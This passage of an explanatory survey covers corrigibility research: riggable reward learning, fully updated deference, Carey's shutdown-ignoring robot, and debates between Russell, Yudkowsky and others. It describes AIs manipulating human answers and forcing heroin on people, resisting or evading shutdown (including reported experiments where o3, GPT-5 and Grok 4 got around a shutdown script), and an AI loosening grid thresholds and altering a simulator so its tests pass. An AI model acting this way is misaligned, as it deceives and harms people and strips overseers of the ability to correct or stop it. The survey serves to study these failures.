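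An agent that can't choose whom it asks can still steer the answers in subtler ways. Armstrong suggests that it could ask when people are tired, use words they understand differently, or pick examples that lead them towards its preferred answer. For example, people judge pulling a lever so that a train kills one person differently from pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar, so an agent that generalises from examples could ask about whichever case suits it. At the extreme, it could threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

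### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Shah, Freire and colleagues recommend that an AI learn what people want while it works on the task. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) warn in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that if the AI maximises a reward function while still learning it, it can also optimise the human feedback. They mention an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password but also reveals it, because the algorithm earns reward when the user enters the password correctly.

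Their theory covers any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions based on a complete history, meaning everything the agent did and observed. They call every such rule a learning process, even one that lets the agent write its own reward function.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only finding out facts about its environment. Each possible environment $\mu$ comes with fixed probabilities for the reward functions $R$, and the history $h$ matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

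$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A process is *riggable* if the agent's behavior can change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. Otherwise, it is unriggable. Unriggability generalizes Armstrong's original conservation condition.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these properties with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who treats the answer of the first parent asked as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and medicine earns 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not which career they favour, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

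Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The odds are 50–50 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child still influences which career is "right" by choosing which parent to ask.

An agent with a riggable process may act against every goal it could have. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields 1. Asking her is the worse action whichever career is right, and the child does it only to become a banker. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to this behaviour. An agent with an unriggable process never behaves this way.

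Unriggable processes have problems too. In another of the paper's examples, an agent will play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. It normally gets a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Whether or not it does, there is a 50 percent chance that it will be rewarded for a white win and a 50 percent chance that it will be rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward and loses on purpose.

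The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a cruder case, in which an AI forces a person to answer at random. If the AI started at 50–50 between cake and death, a forced answer has the same odds, so the average doesn't change. In Armstrong's original example, a forced random answer is worth 2 to the agent, the same as an honest one, so the agent would force an answer if that were slightly less trouble. Armstrong's stronger condition forbids this because, if the programmer would honestly say "cake", asking properly makes the agent certain of cake, while forcing a random answer leaves it at 50 percent.

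Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one. This is only partly reassuring, because the matching process may learn about very odd reward functions. In the example of the child with two independent parents, if both parents would answer "banker", the right reward under the matching process has to be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The two processes also lead to the same best behaviour, so the chess player would still throw the game under the matching process.

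### An agent that walks past its parents

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's problem in a small simulation, where an agent learns by trial and error. It moves around a grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The agent loses 0.1 points each turn. If it asks neither parent, it stays at 50–50 between the two careers.

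They compared this agent with a "counterfactual" agent, which uses the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default plan. That plan was to walk straight to the mother, so the correct career was by definition the one she would name.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
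|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, unknown | asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent behaves as in the sophisticated version of cake or death. Asking would commit it to a career worth at most 1 point, so it avoids the question, takes the money at half value, and does worse by the mother's standard than if it had asked. When the mother would say "banker", it walks over to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer changes its reward function. When the parents might disagree, it asks the father only because he is closer.

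The counterfactual agent avoids all of this. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If someone tells an AI to maximise the reward people will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward people would have written had they never turned it on, writing the message itself doesn't help it learn what that reward is.

Outside a grid, designers would have to define the counterfactual precisely, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They would also have to do this in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to take corrections during a task, since the AI could manipulate the same process that lets people correct it.

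An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post, Armstrong imagines two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI that picks a guard at random and believes the answer has a proper learning process, even though it may well have asked the liar. An AI that first makes sure which guard is honest has a riggable process, even though its approach sounds more sensible. If it is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and expects an inconvenient answer from him, it can stop investigating just short of certainty and never ask.

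A commenter on the post objected that even the word "uninfluenceable" is too reassuring. Suppose a process always settles on a reward function that counts how often the AI's teacher smiles. The AI can't change that reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the AI still has a strong reason to drug the teacher into smiling.

### Offering heroin or giving it

Shah restated the problem without mathematics in a comment on Armstrong's post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. An AI can offer a person heroin or give it to her without asking. Its designers have set its rewards so that asking before an action always earns more than acting without asking. If the AI gives her heroin, it sees her look of ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, she says no, and it concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking first is worth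 1.

Asking is better by 2 points in both cases. But the AI compares the 5 points it will have if it gives her the drug with the 1 point it will have if it asks, so it gives her the drug. Shah found it strange that the AI knows how each action will change its reward function. Armstrong replied that this was a key part of the problem, since the AI can influence what the person says instead of just discovering it.

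The bonus for asking fails because it is part of the reward function that the AI is choosing. A bonus above 6 points would make the AI ask in this example, but designers could set the bonus high enough in general only if they knew in advance how much the AI could gain by manipulating people.

### Preferences that come before the question

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) extended the charge of manipulation to assistance games. Several people disagreed in the discussion below the post, which included Taylor and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One example there is a robot that can deliver a package to someone's home or, using more energy, to her office. If the robot's goal is defined as whatever she says when it asks, it has a reason to make her say "home".

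Armstrong's critics replied that no sensible designer would define the goal like that. In an ordinary Bayesian model, the person's preference exists before the AI acts and causes what she says. If the AI forces her to say "home", the force explains her words in a correct model, so the AI learns nothing about where she wants the package and gains nothing by forcing her. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* had made a similar point. If a "world" includes what the programmer would say if asked, an agent that can foresee the answer "cake" already knows that it is in a cake world.

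The critics also doubted that a mistake in the model would bring back the incentive to steer the answer. They argued that if the AI doesn't realise it can influence what the person says, it has no reason to try, and if it does realise this, it won't treat an answer it has forced as evidence of what the person wants. One critic could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaves as Armstrong fears.

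Shah defended assistance games in much the same way, but he also described a system that would rig its own learning. It has an estimator, which uses a fixed rule to infer what people want, and a controller, which chooses actions to maximise the estimator's final score. If the controller has information that the estimator lacks, it can give the estimator misleading evidence. Shah advises having one agent do both jobs and maximise expected reward under its original prior.

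Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) that a fixed preference can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a patient wants an operation only if she consents to it. An AI that is sure the operation would help her has a reason to talk her into consenting, because it can do more for her if she does. It need not change its view of what she wants, since her preference already covers both consenting and refusing. Similarly, an AI might conclude that people don't want heroin if it asks them first, but do want it once it has forced it on them. The estimator's conclusions would then support the controller's choice to force heroin on people, and neither component would have manipulated the other.

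*Heroin model* describes an AI that treats human preferences as unchangeable historical facts and assumes that people act rationally on them. At first it judges that heroin is probably bad and doesn't give it to anyone. Then it learns that people mildly avoid heroin if they have never had it, but seek it desperately after a forced dose. This behaviour is rational only if people strongly like heroin once it has been forced on them, so the AI forces it on them. Learning more about how people behave has made the AI more dangerous, and further observation can't correct it, because any behaviour looks rational under some preference.

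A commenter objected to Armstrong's argument that an addict's desperate search for heroin shows that she wants more, but not that she is better off than if she had never taken any. Lowering her utility by 1,000 points in every case where she has had heroin would not change her predicted behaviour. The evidence Armstrong describes therefore doesn't settle whether the AI would force the drug on her, which depends on the AI's prior.

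Armstrong and Shah ended up disagreeing less than they had at first. Armstrong added a note that he had misunderstood Shah's point. He agreed that an AI doesn't rig its learning if its prior and its updates concern things it truly can't influence. Shah agreed that a bad prior or a bad rule for updating can still lead to bad behaviour, and said he had meant only that rigging wouldn't be the cause.

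I find no reason to prefer one label over the other for the patient who is talked into an operation.

The designer has to specify which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable. Armstrong compares heroin with strawberries. Most people would not object if an AI gently argued someone into trying strawberries, which she expects to dislike but would come to love. They would object if it forced heroin on her or prevented her from ever acquiring a new taste. All three influence what she will later want, and a very persuasive AI might barely distinguish arguing from forcing. Shah accepted that assistance games don't come close to addressing how people's preferences change.

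### Separating the wording from the goals

Another proposal leaves the AI's goals unchanged but prevents them from influencing how it words its questions. It came up in an online discussion of an AI that does nothing unless it has an acceptable plan. Such an AI has a reason to ask a person whether a doubtful plan is acceptable, and therefore a reason to phrase the question in whatever way will get a yes.

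Under the proposal, the part of the AI that has goals can only press a button. The button sends a person data from inside the system, and that part of the AI does not control what the data contains. The person examines the data with tools for interpreting the AI's internal workings, then edits the AI's motivations directly. Suppose the AI has a plan that would solve global warming but is unacceptable under the AI's criteria. It can press the button in the hope that the person will change the criteria, but it can't argue for the change.

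This would prevent leading questions and ambiguous wording, but the AI could still press the button when the person is tired, or arrange beforehand for a more agreeable person to receive the data, as with Harry and Gertrude. The proposal therefore also requires the AI to be motivated not to manipulate people or sabotage its own controls, which is a large part of what the separation was meant to achieve. Another participant doubted the criteria. If the AI searches for plans that pass a handwritten list of requirements, it will tend to find plans that meet every item but violate a requirement that people forgot to include.

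## The case that learning ends in confident error

An AI could ask honest questions without trying to steer the answers and still end up refusing correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects this of any AI that defers to people only because it can learn from them. Once it has learned what it can, it has no reason left to defer, and if it has learned the wrong thing, people can no longer stop it. He calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

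### The sixth option

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains alignment ideas, describes an AI that considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, equally likely to be right. They differ so much that no outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI believes that people, left to themselves, would bring about an outcome that scores fairly well under whichever function is right. It starts to act mostly on $U_1$, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that $U_1$ is wrong, which leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ equally likely.

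Arbital gives the AI five options, and then adds a sixth. To put numbers on them, suppose each function's best outcome is worth 100 by that function and 0 by the others. A compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ is worth 55 by each of them. What people would achieve without the AI is worth 70 by the right function. Resisting shutdown and learning more takes effort worth 5 points.

| Option | Worth if $U_2$ is right | Worth if $U_3$ is right | Expected utility |
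|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry on with $U_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Switch to $U_2$ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 3. Switch to $U_3$ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4. Pursue the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 5. Shut down and leave matters to people | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Among the first five options, the AI prefers to shut down whenever

$$\tfrac12 U_2(u) + \tfrac12 U_3(u) < \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3),$$

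where $u$ is the outcome of its best compromise, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are what people would achieve if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. In the table, 55 is less than 70. People can be much less capable than the AI and still win this comparison, because they aim at the right function and the AI has to hedge. With a wide range of dissimilar functions, hedging does even worse. But if $U_2$ counts paperclips and $U_3$ counts staples, a universe half full of each probably beats anything people would do, and the AI does not shut down.

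The sixth option is hard to rule out because it relies on the same belief that made shutdown attractive. The AI was willing to leave matters to people because it thought their actions depend on which function is right. If so, it can learn which function is right by watching or asking them.

A designer might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn more from people. Arbital argues that this defeats the purpose. If people would behave the same way under $U_2$ and $U_3$, and that behavior does well under both, then the AI can probably find something that does even better under both. If the AI's uncertainty has nothing to do with human behavior, it has no reason to defer to people.

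An AI can stop asking before it is certain. If it is split 60–40 between two functions, and can think of no question or observation that would shift those odds enough to be worth the trouble, it has finished learning for practical purposes. It then pursues the weighted average of the two as if that were its goal. The AI can also foresee this, which gives it a reason to protect itself from shutdown while it is still unsure, so that it can act on what it learns later.

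Arbital writes $T$ for the utility function the AI would arrive at after taking in all the evidence it could reasonably get. If $T$ is close to what people want, the designers could safely let the AI improve itself as fast as it can. If $T$ is far from what people want, a sufficiently intelligent AI behaves much like one that had $T$ as a fixed goal from the beginning. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its learning rules, since new rules would lead it away from $T$.

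The AI would accept shutdown under these conditions only if it believed that its own conclusions would be worse than people's even after it had allowed for that fact. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the man's situation, but Arbital doesn't claim to have a method for making an AI believe this about its own conclusions.

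### How an AI becomes sure of something false

All this would be harmless if learning reliably led to the truth. But if the AI's hypotheses leave out the truth, more evidence can make it extremely confident of something false.

Suppose Alice's assistant assumes that the hotels it finds are worth between −10 and 90 points to her, so that she would like 90 percent of them. They are really worth between −40 and 60, and she would like only 60 percent. The assistant is unsure only about how Alice answers questions. It thinks she either answers truthfully, and should say yes 90 percent of the time, or answers at random, and says yes 50 percent of the time. In fact she answers truthfully, and says yes to 60 of 100 hotels.

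According to the assistant's model, a yes is 1.8 times as likely if Alice is truthful (0.9/0.5), and a no is 5 times as likely if she answers at random (0.5/0.1). If it starts from even odds, its odds that she answers at random are now

$$\frac{5^{40}}{1.8^{60}} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{12},$$

or more than 4 trillion to one. On a logarithmic scale, each answer shifts the odds by 0.4 ln 5 − 0.6 ln 1.8, or about 0.29 on average, so 100 answers shift them by about 29. (The unit is the *nat*, which belongs to natural logarithms as the bit belongs to logarithms in base 2.)

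The assistant is now almost certain of something false, and the alternative it rejected was also false. It estimates that booking a room without asking is worth 40 points and obeying a random answer is worth 20, so it stops asking. For Alice, booking without asking is actually worth 10 points and asking is worth 18. If the assistant asked again and she refused, it would become five times as confident that her answers mean nothing. She would have to say yes about 50 times in a row to bring it back to even odds.

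Suppose the assistant had also considered the true explanation, that Alice answers truthfully and likes 60 percent of the hotels. After the same 100 answers, it would be much less confident, favoring the truth over random answering by only about 7.5 to 1, because 60 percent and 50 percent are hard to tell apart. The figure of 4 trillion is so large because the only alternative fits Alice's answers so badly, and it does not show how well random answering fits them.

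### Carey's counterexamples

The mistake may also be in the AI's code. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that learns what a human wants from the orders she gives. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 points if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1.

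In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. It then prefers that action whatever $\theta$ is. Its uncertainty about $\theta$ doesn't help, because the mistake is in the formula for the action's value. A sign error and $\theta = 1$ occur together 5 percent of the time, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5 points. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the human would do better not to use the robot at all, whatever orders she plans to give.

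Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can use after the robot has started on the risky action. The faulty robot ignores the button. It assumes the human gives the best order more than 99 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. According to its reward function, shutting down is never the best choice, so it treats the shutdown order as one of the rare random ones. Alice's assistant made the same kind of inference when it attributed her refusals to random answering.

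Carey's remedy is to hard-code the robot to shut down when ordered to. The human can then tell it to take the safe action, and shut it down if it takes the risky one. The human gets 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But this works only if the robot can't bypass the point where the human could stop it. Otherwise the faulty robot will do so, and the human will again lose 50 points.

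A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robot shut down, so it never does anything useful. Carey also tries a version of Armstrong's indifference proposal, in which the robot earns as much by shutting down as it would have expected to earn by continuing. The faulty robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would take a little effort, but avoids the button if doing so would bring even a slight gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

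Carey chose the 10 percent error rate and the 50-point loss himself, so his examples don't show how often such failures would happen. They do show that whether the robot obeys a shutdown order depends on the same code and assumptions as everything else it does. People want a shutdown button for when that code or those assumptions have failed. Carey would prefer a system that follows shutdown orders as long as one small module works, and people could check that module separately.

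Designers can also test for mistakes. In one proposal that Carey discusses, the robot obeys the human for a trial period and then checks how well its model predicts her orders. Such a check might catch the mistake in Alice's assistant, because random answering would not explain why she turns down some hotels and not others. But Carey argues that a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will resist correction when it has another kind.

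*Human Control* (2023), a later review, reports that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives an AI an incentive to accept corrections across plausible toy examples. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi has since claimed a complete formal solution for the off-switch game. He divides the AI's objective into separate parts, which include deference, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth and having little impact, and ranks them so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a loss of deference. This abandons the hope that uncertainty about people's preferences would be enough to make an AI defer.

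### Russell's reply to Yudkowsky

In October 2022, Russell and Yudkowsky debated the problem in comments on a blog post, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) The post describes a hypothetical AI that is sure people want it to fill the universe with paperclips in their favorite color, but doesn't know which color that is. When they try to shut it down, it asks them which color they like best. They say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI asked sincerely and acted on a truthful answer, but it was unsure only about the color.

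Russell thought the example misrepresented his proposal. An AI could be certain of such a bad utility function only if its designers had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting paperclips in one of a few colors. He has in mind a weak prior over many possible utility functions, which gradually narrows as the AI gathers evidence. While it has more to learn, the AI acts cautiously, observes and asks permission.

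He also disputed the force of the sixth option. In the off-switch game, "stay on and keep observing" is just another action the AI can propose to people. If the AI isn't sure they will allow it, for instance because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask first. If the action is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell doesn't see why anyone should object. This answers part of the argument, but people who reach for an off switch may want to prevent what the AI would do after it finished observing, as well as stop its current action.

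Russell thinks that even a prior that excludes the truth might be good enough. Suppose the prior leaves out people's true utility function but includes one so close to it that an AI maximizing it would give people at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had. He thinks people would probably still be far better off than if they had pursued their goals unaided.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to state a rule that would come so close. He thought that if an AI updated any rule people can write down today until further evidence was no longer worth collecting, the rule's average would be far from human values. An AI that maximized that average would destroy everything people value. He conceded that a good enough rule might exist, and that an AI built with it would need no correction. But if the designer left out a single line of code, the AI would not let anyone add it later.

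Russell objected that learning human values is still progress, even if someone has to write the rule for learning them. A programmer asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number who writes a correct algorithm, instead of working it out in her head, has done more than move the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a complete description of them, but denied that this makes the AI any easier to shut down if the rule is wrong.

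They also disagreed about whether anyone can build such an AI. Yudkowsky had argued that developers don't know how to give an AI even a simple goal like making paperclips. Russell answered that this is at most true of systems based on deep learning, and pointed to the game-playing program AlphaZero, which combines deep learning with old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky conceded the point for goals in a precisely defined environment, such as a board game. But he said although developers can reward a system for what a webcam shows, they still can't direct it to the actual paperclips in front of the camera.

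The blog post concludes that the answer depends entirely on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's conclusion about a near miss depends on how he measures the error. He measures it by the result after the AI has done its best to maximize the slightly wrong function, and by that measure his conclusion is hard to dispute. Designers, however, can usually only compare a learned function with people's judgments of fairly ordinary cases. A function that matches 99.9 percent of those judgments could still give its highest score to some bizarre outcome, and a capable AI would look for that outcome.

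### Vendrov and Christiano

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov defended the uncertainty approach by separating two problems that he thinks Arbital's example conflates. In the example, the AI gives zero probability to what people really want. Vendrov doubts that any advocate of the approach would accept such a prior, so he assumes instead that people's true utility function is one of the three the AI considers.

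The AI then refuses to shut down because it believes that shutdown would be worse under any of the three functions, including the true one. If it is right, shutting it down would be a mistake by people's own standards, and there is nothing to fix. It could be wrong, but Vendrov expects such errors to become rarer as AI systems become more capable. He admits that a bug could still give a capable AI false beliefs, but he thinks that objection applies to almost any approach to alignment. He takes more seriously the worry that competition leads developers to select models more for effective action than for accurate beliefs, though he thinks this has little to do with fully updated deference.

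One commenter objected that the AI's standard for what counts as an error comes partly from its prior, so an AI with a bad prior isn't making a mistake by its own standard, and greater capability won't help. Vendrov also mentions a very broad prior, covering every utility function a computer program could express. Another commenter asked where an AI with this prior would get the model of human behavior it needs to learn from people.

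Paul Christiano largely agreed with Vendrov's analysis but drew a different lesson from it. An AI still needs a procedure for learning values that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is extremely difficult to find, and they want AI systems to accept correction so that people can survive a failure to find one. Setting the problem of the prior aside removes their reason for wanting an off switch. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about values won't protect people from a bad procedure for learning them.

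Christiano thought the approach could still be useful, since an AI may be a long way from having learned everything and its uncertainty could help until then. He understood Russell to hope that cognitive science can keep up with progress in AI, so that there is always a good enough account of human preferences for current systems. Christiano found it mostly plausible that this could work for a brief period. He was less enthusiastic than Russell because he thought an AI was unlikely to kill everyone out of real doubt about whether people would mind. Vendrov agreed that the approach could serve as a stopgap and thought the extra time could prove decisive.

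### Why a capable AI can do worse than an ignorant one

A wrong objective does more damage when the agent pursuing it is more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a capable agent that has a wrong objective with an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, where it is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

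In a less extreme example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid. The company rewards it for reducing the number of outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent AI would have struggled to get any software change accepted.

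Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a designer has to tell a highly capable agent before it becomes safe. Let $r^*$ be the true reward function and $\hat r$ the one the agent pursues. To keep the agent's expected performance above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the information that $\hat r$ contains about $r^*$ must satisfy

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

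Here $p$ is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. The second factor measures the distance between two coin tosses with the given chances of success, and grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. It is multiplied by $1/p$ because the agent may be unable to bring about a given safe outcome, in which case it needs to know which others are safe.

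For example, suppose picking out a safe outcome takes 1,000 bits, the threshold is 0.5, and $p$ is one in a million. The designer must then convey about 500 million bits to specify a safe objective in advance. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 500 million answers. Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers could be far larger.

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax the second assumption by sorting outcomes into groups and letting the agent generalize perfectly within a group but not between groups. They argue that the requirement may still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be ones that can be reached in the same circumstances.

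In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes a similar assumption in a different theorem about shutdown. Thorstad argues that AI systems learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. If human preferences have enough structure of this kind, designers may need to convey much less than the theorem suggests.

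The theorem doesn't cover Russell's proposal, because his AI keeps learning about people while it acts. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. They do prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poor objective useful. An AI that stops asking after a long period of learning then pursues a fixed objective, though by then people may have told it far more than any designer could have specified in advance.

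### When people beg the AI to stop

Thorstad doubts that an AI would carry on towards a catastrophe while people were pleading with it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, who wants to eat the disgusting things he picks up on walks but drops them when told to, because he prefers dropping them once Thorstad has asked. Likewise, an AI that prefers to keep running may prefer to shut down after an urgent request. The request is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, and the AI may also care about respecting people's requests.

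The strength of the evidence depends on when the AI expects people to protest. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 points and will otherwise gain 20, for an expected gain of 9.8. People then beg it to stop, which it expects them to do in 95 percent of the cases where the plan is catastrophic.

| How often the AI expects protests against a harmless plan | Chance of catastrophe after the protest | Expected value of going ahead |
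|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | −480 |
| 50% | 1.9% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 1% | 9.8 |

In the first case, the protest persuades the AI to stop. In the last, it has no effect, because the AI thinks people object to unfamiliar plans whether or not the plans are dangerous. Protesting more loudly helps only if the AI thinks people shout louder when the danger is real.

Thorstad acknowledges that his argument depends on the AI caring about human preferences and not being badly confused about them, even when people state them emphatically. He thinks those who predict catastrophe have to show that an AI would lack these qualities, and he points out that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring their most desperate warnings. If Yudkowsky is right about where every known learning rule ends up, an AI would be confused in this way, but his claim is a prediction he hasn't proved. Carey's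 faulty robot shows that such confusion is possible in principle.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 AI models solved a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but was still 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the user's instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

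Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But the task gave the models no reason to think the user was wrong about her own interests, so the experiment doesn't test how a confident AI would respond to a plea it had already found a reason to discount.

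An AI that has finished learning what people want may still have a use for their corrections. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an AI would see human oversight as nothing but a hindrance only if it considered both its goal and its own competence settled. If it expects people to catch mistakes in how it pursues the goal, it has a reason to keep them in charge even when it has no more questions about the goal. Clark adds that an AI that considers both settled, and has the correct goal of promoting human welfare, would not kill the people it is supposed to help, but could still try to keep them from ever using their power to stop it.

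## The case for asking whenever a situation is unfamiliar

An AI that asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption may fail to ask because its model of the user is wrong. Some researchers therefore propose that the AI ask when its experience doesn't settle what to do, even if it expects its best guess to turn out fine.

### Learners that can say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that is not allowed to guess. For each new case, it must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it is shown the right answer. The learner succeeds in this framework, called KWIK, if it says "I don't know" only a limited number of times. Li and colleagues designed KWIK for learners whose own exploration affects which examples they see, so future cases may look quite unlike past ones.

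Taylor and colleagues describe roughly how such a learner works. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when all of them agree. For example, an assistant that clears out old files might have three hypotheses about what its user wants to keep. She might want the files she has opened this year, the files she wrote herself, or photographs. The assistant deletes an old spreadsheet that somebody sent her because all three hypotheses allow it. It asks about an old essay of hers because she would want to keep it under the second hypothesis but not the others. If she says "keep it", the assistant drops the first and third hypotheses. If she says "delete it", it drops the second. Every question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the assistant asks at most two questions. It asks whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree, however probable each one is.

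Taylor and colleagues want AI systems to recognise when their past experience is too limited for a critical decision, a problem they call *inductive ambiguity identification*. They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well with little training. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect brightness. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told them that a classifier in his own laboratory had similarly identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. A KWIK learner that had considered both "type of tank" and "brightness" would ask for help the first time it saw an American tank in sunshine.

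Taylor and colleagues find other methods less suitable. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Active learning*, in which a learner asks people to label the examples that would best distinguish between its hypotheses, usually assumes either that the hypotheses are very simple or that future cases come from the same source as past ones. The second assumption fails if the Soviets start to disguise their tanks because the army is using the network. *Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one about 95 percent of the time, which is not often enough if a single error could be very serious.

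KWIK has efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, and it requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. If none of the file assistant's hypotheses concerns other people's files, they may all agree on deleting the sister's thesis. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the requirement that one hypothesis be exactly correct. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when the hypotheses are simple linear rules. They write that a learner would ideally detect that none of its hypotheses fits the world well and flag its predictions as doubtful.

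### Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the AI judge unfamiliarity by distance instead of by disagreement between theories of the world. At each step the AI sees a situation, represented as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either acts or asks a *mentor*, a person who shows it what she would do. It never learns how risky its own actions were. Their examples of mentors are a doctor who supervises an AI doctor and a driver who can take over from a robotic car.

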